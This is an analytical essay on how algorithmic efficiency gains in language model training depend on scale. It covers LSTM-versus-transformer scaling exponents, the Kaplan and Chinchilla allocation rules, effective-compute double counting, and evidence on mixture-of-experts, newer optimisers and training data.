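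The exponents of the two transformers are so close that Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements between them as scale-invariant. The choice between SGD and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, also made about the same difference at every scale they tested. These results support, but don't prove, the idea that most improvements to transformers since 2017 are fixed multipliers. If the difference of 0.004 between the two exponents is real, the modern transformer's advantage over the older style would roughly double between the scale of these experiments and 10^22 FLOP. The experiments are too small to distinguish such a slow increase from no increase.

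### The gain at each scale

The formula for two scaling laws with different slopes turns these fits into a gain function. The exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. With C as the LSTM's training compute in FLOP, the modern transformer's gain is:

gain ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

This gives a transformer advantage of about 7 times at 10^16 FLOP, 26 times at 10^18 and 360 times at 1.3 × 10^22, the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. A transformer run of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP would therefore match an LSTM run of 10^18. Under the formula, the two designs are equally good at about 10^13 FLOP, which is too little to train a useful language model of either kind.

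At the transformer's own compute the gain is larger, because the LSTM that matches such a run sits much further along its own line.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this compute | Gain if the modern transformer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 90 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 360 | 3,600 |

In the bottom row, a transformer using about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The right-hand column applies when effective compute is measured against an LSTM.

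The older-style transformer has a lower gain, around 1,400, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of its own compute. This comparison isolates the switch from LSTMs because it leaves out later improvements to the transformer.

### Reconstructing the progress up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues used their measurements to estimate how much efficiency language models had gained by 2023. They used the typical growth in training compute among notable models, about 4.2 times a year, to get a figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for 2023. From the fitted lines, they found how much compute an LSTM would need to match an older-style transformer trained with that much compute, and multiplied the result by the gains they treat as fixed.

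The total gain is a factor of 3,360. Two changes whose gains vary with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, together contribute a factor of about 1,300. The fixed gains contribute a factor of only about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives the two scale-dependent changes 88% of the total. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, as does the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

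The lines also show that much of this progress happened without any new discovery. At the compute typical of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain over the LSTM at 77-fold, somewhat above the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical data. By 2023 the gain was about 1,300-fold. That 17-fold increase in six years, or about 60% a year, came mostly from using the same design in larger runs.

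The total of 3,360 is about a sixth to a seventh of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. The reconstruction omits better data and better tokenisation, which would account for most of the difference if they are worth the factors of 3 and 1.6, respectively, from the literature. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the 22,000 is itself a rough extrapolation. A reconstruction several times higher or lower would have fit the historical record about as well.

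The result also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which comes from a trend line through many notable models. The largest runs used far more compute. Chinchilla had already used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2022, and at that scale the older-style transformer's gain over the LSTM would be about 3.5 times larger than at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If gains depend on scale, a single figure for progress by 2023 applies to only one size of training run, and the companies with the most compute got considerably more from the transformer than everyone else.

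### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The experiments were tiny by current standards. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token it used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The reconstruction extends the transformer's line to a run about 65,000 times larger. It extends the LSTM's line much further, because an LSTM would need over 10^25 FLOP to match that run. That is nearly 100 million times the compute of the largest transformer in the experiments, and the LSTMs were even smaller.

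Gundlach and colleagues tested how much errors in the slopes matter over such a distance. They kept the gain at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value and made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger. The total for 2023 fell to 485 with the smaller difference and rose to 35,860 with the larger one. The 25% is a test value rather than a measured margin of error, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

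The range would be far wider if the gain at 10^16 were not held fixed, because a change in slope would then shift the lines even where there are measurements. Even the rounding of the published exponents affects the results. Lowering the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0665 in the formula above, with everything else the same, raises the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by about 30%. So calculations from the rounded fits, including those in the table, won't match the paper's decomposition exactly.

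The conclusion that the gain grows with scale holds up better under this test than the total does. In the small experiments, the modern transformer and mixture-of-experts together give about a 16-fold gain over an LSTM. Even the low estimate for 2023, a 485-fold gain, is about 30 times that. To reject the conclusion, a sceptic would have to argue that most of the difference between the slopes is an error or that it disappears in larger models.

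#### Were the LSTMs tuned well enough?

The most plausible source of such an error is the LSTM, because researchers have had years to learn how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They took most of their settings from a 2017 study of models with about 10 million parameters, when researchers trained LSTMs on much smaller datasets. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling, but say it would be too expensive for large models.

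A single setting can matter a lot. The 2017 recipe used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning dropout off lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's scaling law, achieving the same improvement with compute alone would take about 8 times as much, which is about equal to the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at this scale. They corrected this setting, but they could have missed others.

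Poor tuning that hurt all the LSTMs equally would raise the transformer's gain at every scale without changing the slope. It would create a false difference in slope only if it hurt the larger LSTMs more, though not necessarily by much. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the LSTM's reducible loss rises by about 6% relative to the transformer's for each tenfold increase in compute, and turning off dropout alone improved it by 13%.

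Two of the design choices could plausibly have this effect. The LSTMs had one layer at every size and only grew wider, while the transformers grew both wider and deeper. However, Gundlach and colleagues tested LSTMs with two layers and found that one layer did better at both the smallest and largest sizes. The LSTMs also learned from errors over only 32 tokens at a time, a common way to save computer memory, although the sequences were 128 tokens long. This could make it harder for a large LSTM to learn to use its extra memory.

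The experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably also worked against the transformer. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that the transformer's advantage comes from long contexts, and current models work with texts many times longer than those in the experiments. The gain at large scale could therefore be higher than the experiments imply.

The evidence for the transformer's exponent is stronger than for the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues note that Porian and colleagues found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 for transformers in 2024, using the same tokenization and similar data. There is no equivalent check on the LSTM's figure of 0.067. The comparison by Kaplan and colleagues supports the direction of the difference but doesn't provide a second measurement of the LSTM's exponent.

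#### What newer recurrent networks add

More recent studies have tested much larger recurrent networks, which, like the LSTM, carry a memory forward through the text. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. Both designs had the same data and training recipe. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute they tested.

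Beck and colleagues attribute this to the amount of compute that attention requires. Their texts were usually 8,192 tokens long, and a transformer uses a considerable part of its compute to compare tokens over that length. The xLSTM's memory updates need less compute, so the same total can train a larger network. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code. The transformers they compared it with followed the design of Llama 2, from 2023, and a newer transformer might have done better.

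Other modern recurrent designs also seem to scale broadly like transformers. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports this result from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, citing work by Shen and colleagues on models whose compute, like the xLSTM's, grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

The xLSTM is a different network from the LSTMs in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so these results don't show that those LSTMs were badly tuned. The xLSTM's memory cells can process a whole text in parallel during training, and they alternate with the same kind of layer that transformers place between their attention layers. A design with these changes can improve on the LSTM's scaling without using attention.

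The gain of 1,300 compares the transformer with a plain, one-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012, not with recurrent networks in general. If nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have found a recurrent design with a similarly steep line some years later, which would have provided at least some of the gain. The experiments can't show that attention was the only way to achieve it.

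#### Better data and other omissions

Gundlach and colleagues didn't compare datasets, because losses measured on different bodies of text can't be meaningfully compared. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in training efficiency, though the creators of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. Those tests used up to 10^22 FLOP. If better data also changes the scaling exponent, as some theoretical work suggests, it could contribute more at larger scales.

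The experiments also measure only the loss on ordinary text and leave out the later stages of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models was worth about 10 times as much training compute, but that step mostly came after the period they reconstruct. The 88% share for scale-dependent changes therefore covers only how models learned to predict text up to 2023, and it may not apply to all the progress since.

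### Progress at a fixed training scale

Forethought used the first version of the study to estimate how much slower progress would have been without larger training runs. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew along the historical trend. If training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same innovations would have raised it only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

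A doubling time of 13 months would still be fast, but nearly all of that progress comes from the switch to transformers. By the newer fits, the switch gives about a 60-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. Removing it leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold over eight years, or a doubling roughly every six years. A developer who already had a transformer in 2017 and never increased training compute would have gained very little from the other innovations in this study.

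The fixed-scale figure depends on the scale chosen. The transformer is worth less at 10^16 FLOP than at 10^18, so progress would look slower there, and it would look faster at 10^22. The figure of 155 at 10^18 FLOP is more trustworthy than the 21,400, because 10^18 FLOP is only about five times the compute of the largest transformer run in the experiments. The slower rate is therefore better supported, although it also omits better data and the later stages of training.

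## Why does the size of a gain depend on the older method it is compared with?

In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the gains from two changes vary with training scale. One is the switch to transformers, and the other is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues published one rule in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022. Both rules apply to the same kind of network, so anyone with a formula for the loss can calculate the gain from the newer rule at any scale without training a model.

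### Two rules for the same budget

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer who doubles the size of a model has to halve the text it is trained on. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger models. In their rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues take this to mean that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Under the Hoffmann rule, both grow about 3.2 times.

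In the years after 2020, developers favoured making models larger over training them on more data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about a fifth of what Chinchilla later used.

### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually so that the last adjustments to the parameters are small. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all their runs. Runs that stopped much earlier never reached the small adjustments, so their loss was higher than necessary.

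This explained little of the error. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 procedure with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one part of it at a time. The best model size grew as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent after each correction.

| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent for model size |
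|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no gradual lowering of the learning rate | 0.50 |

A language model's last layer computes a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, an omission that hardly matters for a large model. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, leaving it out understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

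The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 procedure it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Completing it took extra data, so small models seemed to need more data than they did, and the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it does.

The reproduction starts at 0.84 rather than 0.73 because 0.84 is not adjusted for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for their fixed batch size. Porian and colleagues made the same adjustment and got 0.72.

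Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, arrived at a similar explanation mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count embedding parameters, which represent tokens and their positions and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to simulate 20 models in the size range used in 2020, leaving embeddings out of the count. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the formula's constants. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

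The two papers disagree about how much of the error each mistake caused, but both trace the error to small models. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better optimiser settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only slightly in larger ones. These fixes do little for a large model directly, but without them the fitted rule had the wrong slope, which matters more the further someone extends the rule.

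### Calculating the gain

To find the gain, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the 2022 loss formula is true. They calculate the loss of a run that follows Kaplan's rule, then ask how much compute a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss. With N parameters and D tokens, the formula is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. The best split is the one where moving a little compute from text to parameters, or back, makes no difference. This happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the text term. If every run keeps that balance, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), and turning the formula around gives the compute needed for any loss:

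compute needed = 5.4 × 10^19 / (loss − 1.69)^6.5

Kaplan's rule, in the same units, is N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27. Putting these into the loss formula and dividing C by the compute needed gives the gain:

gain = C / (5.4 × 10^19) × (28,700 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.0756)^6.5

Under the old rule, a run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model with 6.4 trillion parameters on only 260 billion tokens of text. The size term of the loss is 0.018 and the text term is 0.262, so 94% of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of text. A balanced run could reach the same loss with about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is about 46-fold.

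In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and found that the formula fits them badly with the published constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula implies that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula again and got about 20, so their constants are the better choice. The table gives the gain with both sets of constants.

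| Compute of the run that follows Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Gain, constants published in 2022 | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 | 17 |
| 10^27 | 185 trillion | 900 billion | 380 | 95 |
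| 10^29 | 5,300 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 3,500 | 630 |

The two rules give the same split near 10^19 FLOP, so the gain there is 1. In smaller runs the old rule makes the model too small, and with the published constants the gain is about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP. In larger runs the old rule makes the model too big, and the gain rises without limit as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for large runs, 6.13 × 10^(−12) × C^0.508, which they suggest using from roughly 10^23 FLOP. At that scale it gives 3.0, while the exact value is 7.3. The approximation omits the size term, which is still 13% of the reducible loss there, and raising the loss to the power of 6.5 magnifies the error. At 10^27 FLOP the approximation gives about 320 instead of 380, which is close enough for most purposes.

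The lower rows of the table extend both rules far beyond the experiments behind them, and nobody would train a model with 5,300 trillion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to break down at or before about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

Developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly even when it was current. Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear for many models which recipe their developers used. For Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan's rule recommends a model of about 720 billion parameters, more than twice Gopher's actual size. With the refitted constants, a balanced run would have needed about a sixth of the compute to match a model that followed the rule, but half the compute to match Gopher. The industry's improvement in 2022 was therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

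The choice of constants also affects how the reconstruction of progress up to 2023 divides the gain between two changes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, and 3.7 to the better balance. With the refitted constants, the factor for balance would be 2.4 and the factor for the switch about 550. The total would stay the same, because they calculated the factor for the switch by dividing the gain of a well-balanced transformer by the factor for balance.

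### A growing gain with no new discovery

The 2022 rule is the same in every row of the table, but the gain rises because the old rule becomes less efficient at larger scales. At large enough scales, almost all the loss of an old-rule run comes from its shortage of text. That part of the loss falls only as C^(−0.0756), about half as fast on a log-log plot as the loss of a balanced run.

The effect is stronger for effective compute, which is calculated from the compute of the developer's own run. With the refitted constants, a balanced run of 10^25 FLOP matches a run of about 9 × 10^26 FLOP under the 2020 rule, a gain of about 93 times. If the developer quadruples training compute the next year and changes nothing else, the gain rises to nearly 240 times. The developer's algorithms haven't improved on the method it was already using, but comparing them with the 2020 rule makes them appear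 to have improved by a factor of about 2.5 in a year, which is close to the historical estimate by Ho and colleagues.

### Progress of 63% a year, or none

Gundlach and colleagues use an imaginary series of models to show how much the choice of older method can matter. All are modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, and each uses more training compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, they are twice as efficient at both the start and the end of the series, so the growth rate is zero.

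The growth relative to dense transformers is zero because mixture-of-experts is assumed to give a fixed gain of 2. If that gain also increases with scale, there would be some growth. The growth relative to LSTMs would still be faster, because it also includes the widening gap between LSTMs and transformers of any kind.

Both rates correctly describe the same models, but they measure different things. The rate relative to LSTMs measures how quickly someone who still used LSTMs would fall behind. Forecasters usually want to know whether next year's methods will be better than this year's, and this rate doesn't guarantee that they will be.

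A future discovery could make the difference much larger. Suppose that doubling compute with a new method improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase does with today's methods. Each doubling would then multiply effective compute by a thousand in today's units and by two in the new method's units. A reader who saw only the first number could infer an explosion in algorithmic research, even if researchers had stopped work after that one discovery.

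### Why gains from different years don't always multiply

Forecasters usually multiply yearly gains together, so three years of threefold gains become a 27-fold gain. Reductions in hardware prices do compound, because a cheaper chip lowers the cost of anything run on it. But an improvement in training may apply only to the models and tasks that mattered when researchers found it.

For example, a way of filtering text might halve the compute needed for a run of 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, a new optimiser might triple efficiency at 10^24 FLOP, where the filter no longer helps because the larger model needs the text it removes. Each gain was real at the scale where researchers measured it, but the combined gain at the new scale is threefold, not the sixfold that a forecaster would get by multiplying them. The same problem arises when the tests change. A tenfold gain on general-knowledge questions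 followed by a tenfold gain in programming doesn't make a model a hundred times more efficient at either.

The argument is right in principle, but it's hard to say how much it matters. Many of the best-known improvements have kept their value. For example, transformers still beat LSTMs, and balanced training still beats Kaplan's rule. The argument probably applies more to choices of data and to training aimed at particular benchmarks, which may account for a large part of recent progress. We can find out by training the old and new recipes in the same setting and comparing them. When Gundlach and colleagues did this for four changes to the transformer, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains.

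When gains depend on scale, each gain has to be measured at the right amount of compute, even for improvements that keep working. Say method B replaces method A, and method C later replaces B. The total gain is B's gain over A at A's compute, multiplied by C's gain over B at the smaller amount of compute that B needs to match A.

Suppose methods A, B and C have scaling exponents of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and all three perform equally at 10^18 FLOP. B can match an A run of 10^23 FLOP with 10^22 FLOP, a gain of 10. C's gain over B at 10^22 FLOP is about 4.6, so its total gain over A is about 46. Using C's gain over B at 10^23 FLOP instead, which is about 6.8, would give an incorrect total of 68. This mistake would make no difference if both gains were the same at every scale, which is why forecasters who use a single multiplier can ignore the issue.

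### Counting the same improvement twice

Readers can't interpret an effective compute figure unless they know which reference algorithm it uses. The most damaging mistake is to combine figures based on different reference algorithms in one forecast.

If a developer trains a modern transformer with 100 times more compute, its reducible loss should fall by 35%, given the scaling exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. An LSTM has an exponent of only 0.067, so it would need about 600 times more compute for the same fall. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows about sixfold when raw compute grows a hundredfold.

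A forecaster could use either number, because a 100-fold increase at the transformer's exponent and a 600-fold increase at the LSTM's exponent give the same predicted loss. It would be a mistake to apply the 600-fold increase to the transformer's scaling law, which would give a predicted 45% fall in loss. The transformer's steeper line already includes its growing advantage over the LSTM, so multiplying by the extra factor of six counts that advantage twice.

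The usual figures for algorithmic progress make it easy to count the same gain twice by accident. A rate of 3 times a year, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023, may include the growing value of the transformer and of better-balanced training as training runs get larger. If so, a forecaster who multiplies that rate by the growth in compute of current models, then judges the result by how current models improve with scale, counts part of the progress twice. Nobody knows how large that part is, because the historical data can't separate new discoveries from old ones used in larger runs.

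The simplest way to avoid the error is to use today's best method as the reference. Its gain is then 1 at every scale, and training it with 100 times as much compute gives exactly 100 times as much effective compute. Any further increase comes from methods that developers don't use yet, including existing ones that only help in larger runs. An older reference also works if the forecaster uses it throughout, including when estimating how much capability each increase in effective compute brings. For forecasts of 2030, the advantage of using today's method is that developers can measure how their current models scale, whereas nobody has trained an LSTM at close to the size of a modern training run.

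## Do newer techniques gain or lose value as training runs grow?

Gundlach and colleagues tested methods that developers had adopted by 2023. Since then, developers have switched to mixture-of-experts designs with many small experts, started to replace the standard optimiser, and put much more effort into training data and reinforcement learning. A forecast for 2030 depends more on these techniques than on the switch from LSTMs. Some gain value in larger runs and others may lose it, and in several cases whether a technique gains or loses depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

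### Mixture-of-experts

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters and account for most of the computation. In a dense model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without using more computation per token.

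Gundlach and colleagues used a fixed gain of 2 for this change, taken from earlier literature. Two studies that measured the gain at several scales found that it is larger and grows with scale.

The first study varied the size of the experts. Earlier designs usually made each expert as large as the layer it replaced, which is wasteful. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to handle three topics in three languages. The model needs nine large experts, one for each combination, if each token goes to only one, but three topic experts and three language experts are enough if each token goes to two smaller ones.

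For *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. They concluded that the best mixture-of-experts run of 10^20 FLOP matches a dense run with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiple exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. The 40-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Their largest model used fewer than 100 million parameters per token, so even their longest runs used less than 10^20 FLOP. Recalculating the multiple from their published constants gives about 19 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP but only 28 at 5 × 10^25, though rounding in the constants may explain part of the gap.

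Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage*, using 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the main comparisons. They found that the gain rises as the model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token, and also as training compute rises. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, their fitted formula simplifies to:

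gain ≈ 4.5 × (C / 10^20)^0.10

| Training compute (FLOP) | Assumed by Gundlach and colleagues | Formula of Tian and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 7 | between 20 and 40 |
| 10^25 | 2 | 14 (extrapolated) | 40 (extrapolated) |

The two studies' estimates of the gain at 10^20 FLOP differ by a factor of more than four. Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the other team used a sparser design and kept the same training settings for all its experiments. Sparsity can't explain much of the gap, because putting the other team's design into Tian and colleagues' formula raises the gain only from 4.5 to about 5.5. The training settings are a more likely cause, because settings that suit one kind of model can handicap the other.

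The lower figures are more credible, partly because Tian and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget. They also tested their prediction in a larger run, training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took about seven times as much compute, but the final losses differed by about 0.01. The mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 across all the benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0.

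The one large exception to the average is BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, on which the dense model scored 48.0 and the mixture-of-experts model 35.7. *The power of fine-grained experts* also cites work in which dense layers did better on certain reasoning tasks. A gain of 7 measured by loss may therefore be worth much less for some abilities.

Older research found the opposite. In 2022, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage as they grow, and that dense models eventually overtake them. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to training models of every size on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need more text to perform well, so enlarging models without adding text puts them at a growing disadvantage. When both kinds of model are trained on the best amount of text for their compute budget, the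 mixture-of-experts advantage grows with scale.

The growth is slow, however. With an exponent of 0.10, the gain from mixture-of-experts grows by about 15% a year for a developer who quadruples training compute every year, without any new discovery. At the same rate of scaling, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by about 70% a year. A fixed gain of 2 may have been right for the designs of 2023, but for current designs it probably understates both the size of the gain and its growth.

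### Optimisers

AdamW, the standard optimiser for years, sets the size of each parameter's step separately. Muon and the related optimisers SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Muon evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage of these newer optimisers shrinks as models grow. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimiser separately. Many published gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. For example, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A well-tuned AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much text as the best alternatives at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as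 much at 1.2 billion. Extrapolating from 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

For a given model size, the gain from these optimisers rose when the models trained on more text per parameter. Larger scale can therefore raise or lower the gain, and developers should expect it to shrink if they make the model bigger but grow if they train the same model for longer.

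Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the gain declines as models grow in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. The best learning rate changes with a model's width, and searching for it on a large model is too expensive, so researchers extrapolate it from small models. Qiu and colleagues derived a separate extrapolation rule for each optimiser. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but the gain quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

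Poor settings can easily hide such a small gain. Qiu and colleagues point out that when the scaling exponent is 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute. If poor settings raise a large model's loss by 2%, they cancel the new optimiser's whole advantage, and the gain appears to shrink as models grow even if it is constant.

Some other evidence also points to a roughly fixed gain. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which Muon kept a gain of 2 from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the original Muon got worse as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon performed consistently in every setting. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) found that Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, but only measured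 this at a single level of loss, which can't show whether the gain changes with scale. Developers have also adopted Muon for some very large models, including the leading Chinese models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). They would have had little reason to choose Muon if it fell behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, although their choice doesn't show how large the gain is.

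There is also some evidence of a steeper slope. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) trained a model of about 100 million parameters on increasing amounts of text and found that the loss fell faster with Muon than with SGD, the basic optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal slopes for SGD and AdamW. Together, the two results are weak evidence that Muon's gain over AdamW grows with scale, because one experiment measured loss against the amount of text, the other measured it against compute, and neither compared Muon with AdamW directly.

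Muon saves less training time than compute. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared it with AdamW on image and video generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss in the same number of steps at every size, but each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the benefit. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found the same pattern in small language models, where Muon won every comparison with equal data but lost to AdamW when both had equal time. Muon's own calculations took more than half the training time in that test, though better implementations can reduce that share.

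Even if the optimiser gave a fixed twofold gain, the highest its supporters report, it would raise effective compute only once. Optimisers could sustain fast yearly growth only if researchers kept finding improvements of this size.

### Data and distillation

Better training data can raise a model's capability without any change to the network or optimiser. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, an argument Anson Ho discusses in his review for Epoch AI. Developers once trained on lightly cleaned web pages. They now filter and mix their sources carefully, pay experts to write material, and use AI models to generate text for the tasks they care about. Companies spend billions of dollars on this work. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August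 2025.

Developers' spending on data shows that they expect it to help, but not how much compute it replaces. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, provides clearer numbers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of a model called BERT while using only 3% of BERT's training compute. Considered alone, DistilBERT was over 30 times more compute-efficient to train. But it needed BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first, and training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

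With distillation, progress in small models can also depend on the scale of the largest ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, makes this argument about the falling cost of running models. A commenter objected that distillation improves efficiency only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a stronger teacher produces a better student of the same size, so small models keep improving as long as large ones do. If the largest runs stopped growing, this source of progress would weaken, even with no change in the small models' own training compute.

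Filtering could lose value in larger runs because good text is limited. Suppose a filter selects the best 10 trillion tokens from a much larger collection. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a balanced run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A run with 100 times more compute needs ten times as much text, so the developer has to loosen the filter, repeat the text or generate more. Gundlach and colleagues also note that developers may have to accept lower-quality data as datasets grow, which makes it risky to extrapolate from small tests.

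In theory, better data could instead be worth more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sorscher and colleagues in which a good enough method of discarding uninformative examples makes loss fall exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than under an ordinary scaling law. The practical comparisons of web datasets described earlier stop at 10^22 FLOP, well below the largest current runs, so they can't show which effect dominates at the frontier.

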